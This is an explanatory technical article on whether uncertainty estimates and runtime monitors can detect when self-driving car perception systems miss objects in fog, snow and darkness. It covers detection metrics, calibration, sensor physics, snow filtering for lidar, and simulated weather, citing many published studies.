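# Whether uncertainty estimates can flag perception failures of autonomous vehicles in adverse weather

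## What does a car's perception system report, and what counts as a failure?

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its perception system uses sensor data to continually report where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians are, how big they are and which way they are moving. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Other software then predicts how the road users will move and plans a path among them. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planned path may not allow for that pedestrian.

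Snow, fog and poor visibility make a car's perception system less reliable, and engineers want the car to detect when this happens so that it can slow down or stop. One proposed tool is an uncertainty estimate, a number meant to be high when the system's output is likely to be wrong. To judge how well these estimates work, we need to know what the system outputs and how researchers count its errors.

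### From sensor data to boxes

The core of a perception system is the detector, a neural network that reports objects as boxes. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In 2D detection the box is a rectangle in the camera image, while in 3D detection it has a position in metres, a length, width and height, a heading and often a speed.

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that many camera detectors share. A first network turns the pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that summarise the visual patterns in each part of the image. The detector then proposes regions that might contain an object. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the Faster R-CNN detector proposes 1,000 regions, while RetinaNet considers 163,206 candidate boxes. For each candidate, one small network adjusts the edges of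 the box to fit the object more tightly, and another computes a score for every class and for "background". The detector discards every candidate whose class scores all fall below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same car, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily.

A detector can miss a real object at almost any stage. It may propose no region that covers the object, shift the box off it, or score it as background. Non-maximum suppression can also delete a well-placed box because a badly placed one scored higher.

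Detection transformers, a newer family of detectors, output a fixed number of boxes, typically hundreds. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that training leads these networks to give one box per object a meaningful score and to push the scores of the others towards zero. Users still have to choose a minimum score for keeping a box. An official demonstration keeps boxes above 0.7, while several studies have used 0.3. An object can therefore count as missed in one study and found in another, even with the same network and image.

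Production systems are more elaborate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Along with internal signals that are harder to interpret, the network still outputs explicit objects, partly so that Waymo's software can check for correctness and safety during the drive. Most published experiments on uncertainty use simpler research detectors, often with a single sensor and recorded data.

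### Matching boxes to real objects

To count errors, researchers need recordings in which people have drawn boxes around the real objects. They compare a reported box with a hand-drawn one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a car measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector reports a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54. If the reported box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.43.

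The usual minimum IoU is 0.5. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, follows a common procedure of sorting the boxes by score, then matching each in turn to the real object it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches that minimum. An unmatched box is a false detection, and an unmatched real object is a missed object. The box that sits 40 pixels off therefore produces one of each.

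Lidar studies often measure the distance between box centres instead. The nuScenes benchmark, a public collection of city driving data, uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) adopts this rule because IoU becomes unstable when an object reflects only a few laser points.

Three measures follow from the counts:

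- Recall is the number of real objects found, divided by the number of real objects.
- Precision is the number of correct boxes, divided by the number of reported boxes.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a snowy street with ten cars in view, a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 might report seven boxes, six of them on cars. With a threshold of 0.2, it might report thirteen boxes, eight of them on cars.

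| Threshold | Missed objects | False detections | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The lower threshold detects two cars that were previously missed, but adds four false detections. F1 barely changes because it weights missed and false detections equally. However, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a false detection may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian or vehicle can cause a collision.

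Raising recall by lowering the detection threshold can produce many false detections. Taylor and his co-authors took YOLOv8x, an off-the-shelf camera detector, and set the threshold separately for each condition so that the detector missed no more than about 20% of objects on average. This produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image on real photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 on night images from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A car probably could not plan a path around a hundred false detections, so lowering the threshold is at best a partial solution.

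Lowering the threshold also doesn't help if the network produced no usable candidate. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) gives a rare full breakdown of missed objects, for a detector that finds drones with an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. Of 15,215 missed objects, 67.6% had a suitable box that scored too low, 21.7% had a box in slightly the wrong place, 8.7% lost their box to non-maximum suppression, and 2.0% had no overlapping box at any recorded score. The proportions may well differ for cars in a snowstorm, but there too, some missed objects leave a weak candidate inside the detector and others leave none.

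Researchers usually summarise a detector by its average precision. They lower the score threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. This is convenient for ranking detectors, but it doesn't specify which threshold the car will use or how many objects it will miss at that threshold. Park and colleagues note that it also favours keeping every box, because extra low-scoring boxes can extend the curve to the right but cannot reduce the area already under it.

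### Noise and ignorance

A detector's output may be doubtful for two broad reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or lost information in the sensor data. In dense fog, much of the light from a car far ahead scatters before it reaches the camera, and the pixels where the car should appear are nearly uniform grey. Further training cannot restore the lost information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If all its training images show clear roads, a parked car under thick snow may have an unfamiliar shape even in a sharp picture, and winter training data would help.

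Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a distant object that returns only a few lidar reflections, and epistemic uncertainty with an object absent from the training data. Bad weather can easily cause both at once, since falling snow hides things and also looks unlike the training images. Engineers can estimate aleatoric uncertainty, for instance, by training a network to predict its own error margin, and epistemic uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks.

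### Can the scores be taken at face value?

A confidence score is itself a simple uncertainty estimate, if it is honest. The technical term is calibration: of all boxes with a score of about 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the boxes into bins by score, takes the gap between mean confidence and precision in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the boxes:

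ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of boxes in bin k, N the number of all boxes, pₖ the precision in the bin and cₖ its mean confidence. An example with 100 boxes and three bins:

| Scores | Boxes | Mean confidence | Correct | Precision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 50 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
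| 0.67 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.08, and most of it comes from the top bin, where the detector is overconfident.

Calibration can worsen when the data change. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error on nuScenes and on artificially corrupted copies of it. On the corrupted copies, the raw scores' error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for a camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for a lidar detector.

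However, a low ECE does not show that a classifier can distinguish between classes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. If 70% of the pictures show cats, its ECE is zero, although it cannot tell a cat from a dog.

A more serious gap for a car is that the ECE leaves out objects the detector misses. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that these objects have no confidence score, so they do not enter the sum. The 39 correct boxes in the table stand for 39 real objects. The ECE would be 0.08 whether the images contained 60 objects, of which the detector missed 21, or 600, of which it missed 561. The review also describes a correction by Conde and colleagues, who count every missed object as a false detection with a confidence of 1. With 21 missed objects,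 this raises the error in the example from 0.08 to 0.24. But the correction works only in the laboratory, not on the road, because someone must have marked the missed objects beforehand.

### The missing box

Uncertainty estimates can help assess the boxes that a detector reports. *Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, describes how they help to spot false detections. In an experiment on street images, a predicted error margin was also a better indicator than the confidence score of how well a box fitted its object. If a detector reports a swirl of snow as a pedestrian, with a confidence score of 0.35 and a wide error margin, those values are a reason to treat the box with caution.

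When the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, and so no score or margin. Its output can be exactly the same as for an empty road. Taylor and colleagues write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". The value of an uncertainty estimate in bad weather therefore depends heavily on whether it can give any sign of an object that the detector never reported.

### Scoring a monitor

A missed object has no box to examine, so many researchers try to assess the whole frame (one camera image or one lidar sweep). They add a monitor, a component that runs alongside the detector and warns when the detections seem unreliable. To test the monitor, they need to label each frame as a failure or not. *LFA* (2026), a study of camera detectors, counts a frame as a failure if at least one real object has no matching box at an IoU of 0.5.

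The detector can miss a car, and the monitor can then fail to flag the miss. These two kinds of error are easy to confuse, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) writes the detector's errors in capitals and the monitor's in lower case. The monitor's rate of undetected failures is the share of failed frames that pass without a warning, and its false alarm rate is the share of good frames that trigger one. Making the monitor more sensitive lowers the first rate and raises the second, much as lowering the detector's confidence threshold reduces missed objects but adds false detections.

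AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all warning thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed frame a higher warning value than a randomly chosen good frame. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied a lidar detector on nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. By this definition, 918 of 6,019 test frames (15.25%) were failures. Their best monitor for detecting these failures reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of them, it had a false alarm rate of 0.759.

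This means the monitor flags about 872 frames with failures and misses 46, but it also triggers a warning on some 3,870 of the 5,101 good frames. Only 18% of the warnings are right. Since 15% of all frames contain a failure, a warning adds very little information. The absence of a warning is more informative, because under 4% of the frames without one contain a failure.

The meaning of a warning depends on how common failures are. If s is the share of frames with a failure, d the share of failures caught and a the false alarm rate, then the chance that a warning is right is s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × a). Imagine a much better monitor, which catches 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5%, and let it watch 100,000 frames:

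| Frames with a failure | Failures caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13,500 | 4,250 | 76% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The monitor and its AUROC are the same in every row. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives a simulated example with rare positives in which the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32. A test set with many failures can therefore make a monitor's warnings look more reliable than they would be where failures are rare. On the road, the same warning is more likely to be correct in a blizzard, where failures are frequent, than on a clear day.

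Counting frames also hides how often a driver or passenger would notice the alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead counts false alarms per minute, for monitors that warn when a planned path leads into a collision. The best monitor caught between 33.6% and 54.0% of the collision episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes. The test data covered 50 minutes of driving, which is far too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm per hour.

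A monitor can also get a high AUROC by solving an easier task than the one intended. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that predict when a driving network will choose a wrong heading. These errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so predicting them from the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, gave an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance. Similarly, a monitor tested on a mix of clear and snowy drives could do well by recognising snow, even if it couldn't tell the snowy frames in which the detector missed a car from those in which it found every car. To find out whether it can, one has to compute the AUROC within a single kind of weather.

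## How do snow, fog and low visibility make sensors and detectors fail?

Weather affects cameras, lidar and radar differently, partly because they use different wavelengths and partly because a camera depends on outside light while lidar and radar send out their own signal. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, rated the effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe enough to cause false detections or failed ones):

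| Sensor | Fog, visibility under 500 m | Dense mist or smoke, under 100 m | Snow | Strong light | Dirt on the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 4 | 5 | 2 while falling, 3 once lying | 5 | 5 |
| Lidar | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Radar | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These ratings are rough, and measurements since then have made some of them more precise.

### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that is left, so the share that gets through falls exponentially with the distance d:

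transmittance = exp(−βd)

The extinction coefficient β describes how dense the fog is. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses 0.06 per metre for the densest fog in its simulated driving scenes. In that fog, about 5% of the light from a car 50 m away reaches the camera, since exp(−0.06 × 50) ≈ 0.05. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its value in clear air, so the visibility in this fog is 50 m. Halving β would double it to 100 m.

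The lost light doesn't leave the image dark, because the droplets also scatter daylight from the surroundings into the camera. The brightness I of a pixel is a mixture of the two:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, t the transmittance and A the brightness of the fog itself. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.1, the road behind it 0.5 and the fog 0.8. In clear air, the car and road differ by 0.4. At 50 m in the dense fog, the car appears at 0.765 and the road at 0.785. This difference of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, and sensor noise can easily hide it. At 25 m the difference is still about 23 steps, so a detector may well find a nearby car in fog that hides a distant one.

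In bad weather, detectors typically fail by missing objects. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) note in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* that camera detectors tend to miss objects in snow and fog, whereas lidar detectors can report objects that don't exist.

### Snow, glare and darkness

Falling snow makes the brightness of an image fluctuate and obscures the edges of objects, while snow on the road covers lane markings. Snow on the camera itself can be worse. Zhang and colleagues describe how flakes melt into slush on the lens or its window, which can then refreeze into an opaque layer.

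K-Radar is a public dataset of 58 driving sequences recorded with camera, lidar and radar. *RAF* (2026) sorts the sequences by the state of the camera image. In 9 of them, snow, rain or fog covers the whole image and no objects are visible, so a better camera detector would not help. Another 28 contain partly covered images.

Glare has a similar effect for a shorter time. A low sun, or its reflection off a glossy surface, can reduce a camera's visibility almost to zero. Lidar can also lose data from the area around a very strong light source.

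Lidar, however, has an advantage over cameras in darkness. Mirza and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on A\*3D, a set of day and night drives. The camera detector's mAP fell from 68.9 by day to 36.5 at night, while the lidar detector's was 60.4 by day and 61.6 at night.

### Five camera detectors outside clear weather

To test how much these effects degrade a detector trained only on images from clear days, researchers need labelled photographs of real bad weather. A common source is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded drives around Switzerland and selected about 1,000 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, with only one of these conditions in each recording. They also photographed the same places in clear daytime weather.

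ACDC's annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear photograph and the original video to label more. They left anything still unclear unlabelled, so a test on ACDC probably leaves out some of the best-hidden objects. The camera also sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, which kept the weather off the lens.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a set of American driving videos. The detectors were three versions of YOLO, which finds all boxes in a single pass, plus Faster R-CNN and the detection transformer DETR. The team tested them on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC images of fog (490), snow (496), rain (1,661) and night (487). The rain set is larger than the one Sakaridis and colleagues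 describe, so its results need some caution.

For each condition, Mahin and colleagues computed the drop in mAP as a percentage of the clear-weather value, and counted any improvement as zero:

| Detector | mAP in clear weather | Drop in fog | Drop in snow | Drop in rain | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.0% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 23.3% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
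| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.0% | 24.4% | 24.1% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3.0% | 24.4% | 35.4% | 62.9% |

The largest drop, 62.9%, is due to darkness rather than fog or snow. It is also an average over four classes, two of which were rare in the night images (57 buses and 22 trucks). At night, the five detectors' performance dropped by 22% to 34% for cars and by 35% to 49% for pedestrians.

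The near-zero drop in fog is misleading too, because the foggy images contained only 23 buses and the detectors happened to do better on these than on the 754 buses in the clear images. Without buses, YOLO11m's mAP would fall by about 2%. Every detector lost between 9% and 13% on pedestrians.

In snow, the scores for cars fell by at most 0.5%, while those for pedestrians fell by 1% to 11%, trucks by 24% to 40% and buses by 45% to 66%. Most of the average drop therefore comes from 173 trucks and 68 buses. Swiss buses may look unfamiliar to a detector trained on American streets, whatever the weather, and the cameras also differed between the two data sets. Results on ACDC's own clear-weather photographs would help to separate these differences from the effect of snow.

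Recall is closer to what matters for safety. These are the values for YOLO11m, the detector with the highest clear-weather mAP:

| Condition | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Rain | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Night | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The detector missed about 53% of the 778 pedestrians in the snowy images and about 64% of the 829 in the night images, compared with 45% in clear weather. Many of the missed pedestrians were presumably small, distant or partly hidden, so these figures don't mean that a car would miss half the people in front of it.

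Faster R-CNN reported many more boxes, including many false ones. In snow it found 84% of cars, slightly more than the 81% in clear weather, but the share of its car boxes that were correct fell from 48% to 28%. The published counts suggest that this share fell because the snowy images contained fewer than half as many real cars, while the number of false car detections stayed at about ten per image. At night, false detections rose to about 13 per image.

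Mahin and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three YOLO versions | 0.016–0.021 | 0.013–0.019 | 0.015–0.017 | 0.014–0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in every other condition. The YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated throughout. YOLO11m's calibration error fell from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, when it missed 40% of cars and 64% of pedestrians. Missed objects don't affect this error because they have no confidence score.

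### How lidar loses objects

A lidar's laser light has to cross the fog twice, so its signal falls with exp(−2βd). In the dense fog from the camera example, this makes a large difference:

| Distance | Light reaching a camera | Laser light surviving the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Droplets attenuate laser light, and those close to the sensor also reflect some of it straight back, which is called backscatter. For each laser pulse, a lidar records how much light returns over time, and every surface in the beam produces a peak. Most lidars output only the two or three strongest peaks. If the fog in front of a car returns more light than the car does, the sensor may report a point in mid-air and discard the one on the car, which can contribute to both a false detection and a missed object.

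Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens. In a car park, they placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar that stores the complete returning signal, and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. They then checked whether the vehicle's reflection was among the three strongest peaks of each laser ray aimed at it. It was for 87.1% of rays where the fog left at least 70% of the reflection's strength, 65.8% where it left 40% to 70%, and 34.9% where it left less than 40%. In the densest fog, a lidar that keeps only the strongest peak would have registered the vehicle with 11.6% of rays.

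*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* points out that artificial weather in test chambers often differs from natural weather in how far the signal travels through it, how evenly it is spread and what its droplets are like. However, recordings from real vehicles also show very short ranges. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, analysed two such recordings in heavy fog and estimated an extinction coefficient of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre and a maximum lidar detection range of 17 to 19 m. At 50 km/h, a car covers 18 m in 1.3 seconds.

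An older data set shows what this does to a detector. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 km through northern Europe in winter and labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain. They trained the same type of detector separately for each sensor, using clear weather only. These are the average precisions for cars in the easiest category:

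| Sensor | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Lidar | 73.5 | 68.4 | 29.0 | 67.5 |
| Radar | 10.3 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |

A camera detector's score can rise in fog even though the images are no better. Bijelic and colleagues explain that this can happen when the scenes become simpler, for example because there is less traffic and fewer cars are hidden behind others. The lidar detector still lost more than half its score in dense fog. In a fog chamber, Bijelic and colleagues found that visibility below 50 m limited lidar's range to about 25 m.

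Snow also harms lidar through backscatter and attenuation. It causes occlusion too, when flakes block the beam so that nothing behind them returns a signal. Flakes near the car appear as a cloud of points, which a detector may mistake for an object. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* lists false positives as a typical effect of snowflakes.

Missing lidar points are less conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow whirled up by a leading car and by the test car itself left gaps in the data in front of and behind the vehicle. They found similar gaps in Canadian recordings without a car ahead, and suggest that whirling snow, flakes on the sensor's window or meltwater may have caused them. A detector may have trouble telling such a gap from an empty road. The overall effect of snow is harder to predict. Yang and Bos (2026), in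 *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection improved as snow became heavier.

### Filtering snow out of lidar data

Engineers can try to remove snow from the lidar data before it reaches the detector. Snowflakes reflect very little light. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) sampled 100 frames from WADS, a set of winter drives with labelled snow points, and found that most snow points had intensities between 0 and 2. Its filter removes every point below 1% of the maximum intensity. Other filters remove isolated points, since snowflakes are farther apart than the points on a car.

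Both rules can remove real objects. A distant pedestrian may return only a few weak points, which also lie far apart because the laser beams spread with distance. In *LIORNet*, Park and Shim (2026) compared several filters on WADS:

| Filter | What it uses | Share of snow removed | Share of deleted points that were snow | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | Distance between points | 75% | 76% | 0.3 |
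| LIOR | Fixed intensity limit | 91% | 83% | 4.8 |
| D-LIOR | Adaptive intensity limit | 88% | 92% | 8.7 |
| LiSnowNet | Neural network | 84% | 95% | 201 |
| LIORNet | Neural network and physical rules | 92% | 67% | 43.5 |

A lidar may complete up to 20 scans per second, so only the two neural networks are fast enough to keep up. LIORNet removes more of the snow than LiSnowNet but also deletes more real points. In a scan of about 65,000 points, 10,000 of them snow, LiSnowNet would leave 1,580 snow points and delete about 430 real ones. LIORNet would leave 800 snow points and delete about 4,500 real ones.

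Park and Shim consider removing snow more important than keeping every point on real objects, because roads and walls remain recognisable without some of their points. This makes sense for a wall with thousands of points, but less so for a pedestrian with ten. The scores count points, so they don't show how many objects a detector would miss after filtering. A stricter filter should reduce false detections caused by snow, but it could also make the detector miss real objects.

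How well the filters work also depends on the sensor. On Park and Shim's own recordings from South Korea, Sweden and Denmark, DROR deleted most of the valid points along with the snow, and LIOR did not remove the snow effectively.

### What radar can still detect

Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm. Panwar and colleagues report that fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres in size, at least a hundred times smaller, so the waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Snow absorbs a little more. Zhang and colleagues estimate a loss of about 6 decibels per kilometre in heavy snowfall. If a car is 100 m away, the signal travels 200 m there and back and loses 1.2 decibels to the snow, which leaves about 76% of its power.

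In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) compared published detectors with their own radar detector on the K-Radar drives. The scores are average precisions for 3D boxes around cars:

| Detector | Sensor | Normal weather | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| MixedFusion | Camera and lidar | 84.5 | 53.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
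| RTNH | Radar | 49.9 | 52.8 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| RADE-Net | Radar | 60.7 | 85.4 | 63.6 | 67.6 |

Radar cannot work better in fog than in clear air, so RADE-Net's score of 85.4 in fog must have another cause. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute it to differences between weather types in the number and distance of labelled cars. These differences make it risky to compare a detector's scores across weather types. But they hardly explain the lidar losses, because the lidar detectors did much worse on the same foggy drives where radar did better. In fog, both radar detectors beat Voxel-RCNN, though the older one, RTNH, did so only narrowly. Leitgeb works for Infineon, which makes radar chips, so an independent comparison would be useful.

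Adding a camera to lidar helped only a little in heavy snow, perhaps because the same snow disturbed both sensors. Radar is the more useful backup there, but its coarse resolution makes small road users hard to recognise. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on several classes, it reached an average precision of 56.8 for cars and only 5.4 for pedestrians, who reflect radar weakly and were rare in the data. When both camera and lidar fail in a snowstorm, radar may therefore still detect a car they miss, but it is much less likely to detect a pedestrian.

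## Do tests in simulated weather predict performance in real weather?

The foggy and clear drives in K-Radar differ in traffic as well as weather, and most recordings of bad weather have the same problem. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that engineers cannot schedule real rain or repeat it at a chosen intensity with the same traffic. Fog also keeps people off the streets, so foggy images tend to show fewer vehicles and pedestrians, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) note in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Labelled data are scarce too. The 74 labelled drives in CADC, an established Canadian set of snowy recordings, come from only three days, according to Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) in *How Hard is Snow?*.

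Engineers can simulate bad weather by adding fog or snow to a recording made in clear weather, keeping the same traffic and the hand-drawn boxes that mark objects. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for example, varies fog, rain and darkness separately on the same street scenes. If a detector misses a car only after such a change, the simulated weather must be the cause. It is less certain that the detector would also miss that car in real fog.

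### Fog in photographs

Sakaridis and colleagues, who also made ACDC, added fog to clear street photographs to create Foggy Cityscapes, an established test set. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how far away the surface in each pixel is.
2. Choose a visibility, which sets the extinction coefficient.
3. Estimate the colour of the fog, usually from the sky or other distant parts of the image.
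4. Mix each pixel's original colour with the fog's, using the formula for a camera image in fog, and keep the original boxes.

Some fog simulations take distances from lidar, whose limited range leaves the far background clear. Others take the fog colour from a blue sky, which makes the fog bluish. Mohamed and Huang built a new simulation, Clear2Fog, to fix both flaws. It estimates distances with a neural network and uses a neutral grey based on more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. They showed 22 people its images next to those of an older set, Multifog KITTI, and the participants judged the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. Some differences from real fog remain, such as shadows that are too sharp.

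### Snow in lidar scans

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, start from a real lidar scan in clear weather and work out what each laser beam would have hit in falling snow:

1. Scatter round, opaque snowflakes at random around the sensor. Their number and sizes depend on the chosen snowfall rate.
2. Find the flakes inside each beam and compute the share of the beam's width that each one blocks.
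3. Compute the strength of every echo, including the one from the original surface. It is proportional to share × reflectivity / distance².
4. Add the echoes together. Each pulse is about 3 m long, so echoes from neighbouring flakes can merge.
5. Keep the strongest peak. If it comes from snow, move the lidar point to that distance. Otherwise leave the point where it was and lower its intensity.

The simulated beam is 15 mm wide at a distance of 5 m, so a flake of 1.5 mm there blocks 10% of it. Suppose the flake reflects 90% of the light that hits it, and a car 50 m away reflects 50%. The relative strengths are 0.9 × 0.1 / 5² = 0.0036 for the flake and 0.5 × 0.9 / 50² = 0.00018 for the car. The flake's echo is 20 times stronger, so the car loses a point and a new one appears in mid-air. (The full model also weakens echoes from very close to the sensor, where the receiver's view only partly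 overlaps the beam.)

Hahner and colleagues also simulate wet roads, which reflect much of the laser light away from the sensor. But they don't simulate snow settling, so the cars have no more snow on them than in the original scan. Tang and colleagues found no other lidar simulation that models snow lying on roads or objects.

### Simulated roads and edited images

A full driving simulator, such as the open-source CARLA, generates the streets, traffic, weather and sensor data. It records the position of every object, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. However, the buildings and cars are artificial too, and the weather is not always convincing. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) describes the rain in CARLA 0.9.14 as unrealistic, with streaks far more conspicuous than the thin, light grey ones in a real photograph. The researchers had to modify the simulator before collecting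 data. Panwar and colleagues, who used CARLA for their foggy driving scenes, advise checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Generative image editors can also add weather to a picture. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used one on both CARLA images and real photographs to create training data. Mohamed and Huang left generative methods out of their study of realism because these methods generally don't let the user set the visibility explicitly. For the same reason, they are poorly suited to finding the visibility at which a detector begins to fail.

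### Training on simulated weather

A simulation can be good enough for training a detector but not for testing one. Training in simulated snow is useful if it improves detection in real snow, but a test also requires similar error rates in both. A detector that misses 20% of cars in simulated snow should miss about 20% in real snow of the same intensity.

Hahner and colleagues provide good evidence that simulated snow helps with training. They trained seven lidar detectors on clear scans, then trained them again with simulated snow and wet roads in every tenth scan. The test data were real recordings from Seeing Through Fog, including 1,404 frames in heavy snowfall. These are the average precisions for cars, each averaged over three training runs:

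| Detector | Clear training, clear weather | Clear training, heavy snow | Training with simulated snow, heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 36.6 | 37.5 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 36.1 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 30.9 | 31.4 |

Every detector improved, by an average of 1.2 points, or about a fifth of the gap between scores in clear weather and heavy snow. For cars 50 to 80 m away, PV-RCNN's score rose only from 8.0 to 8.9, so distant cars remained very hard to detect.

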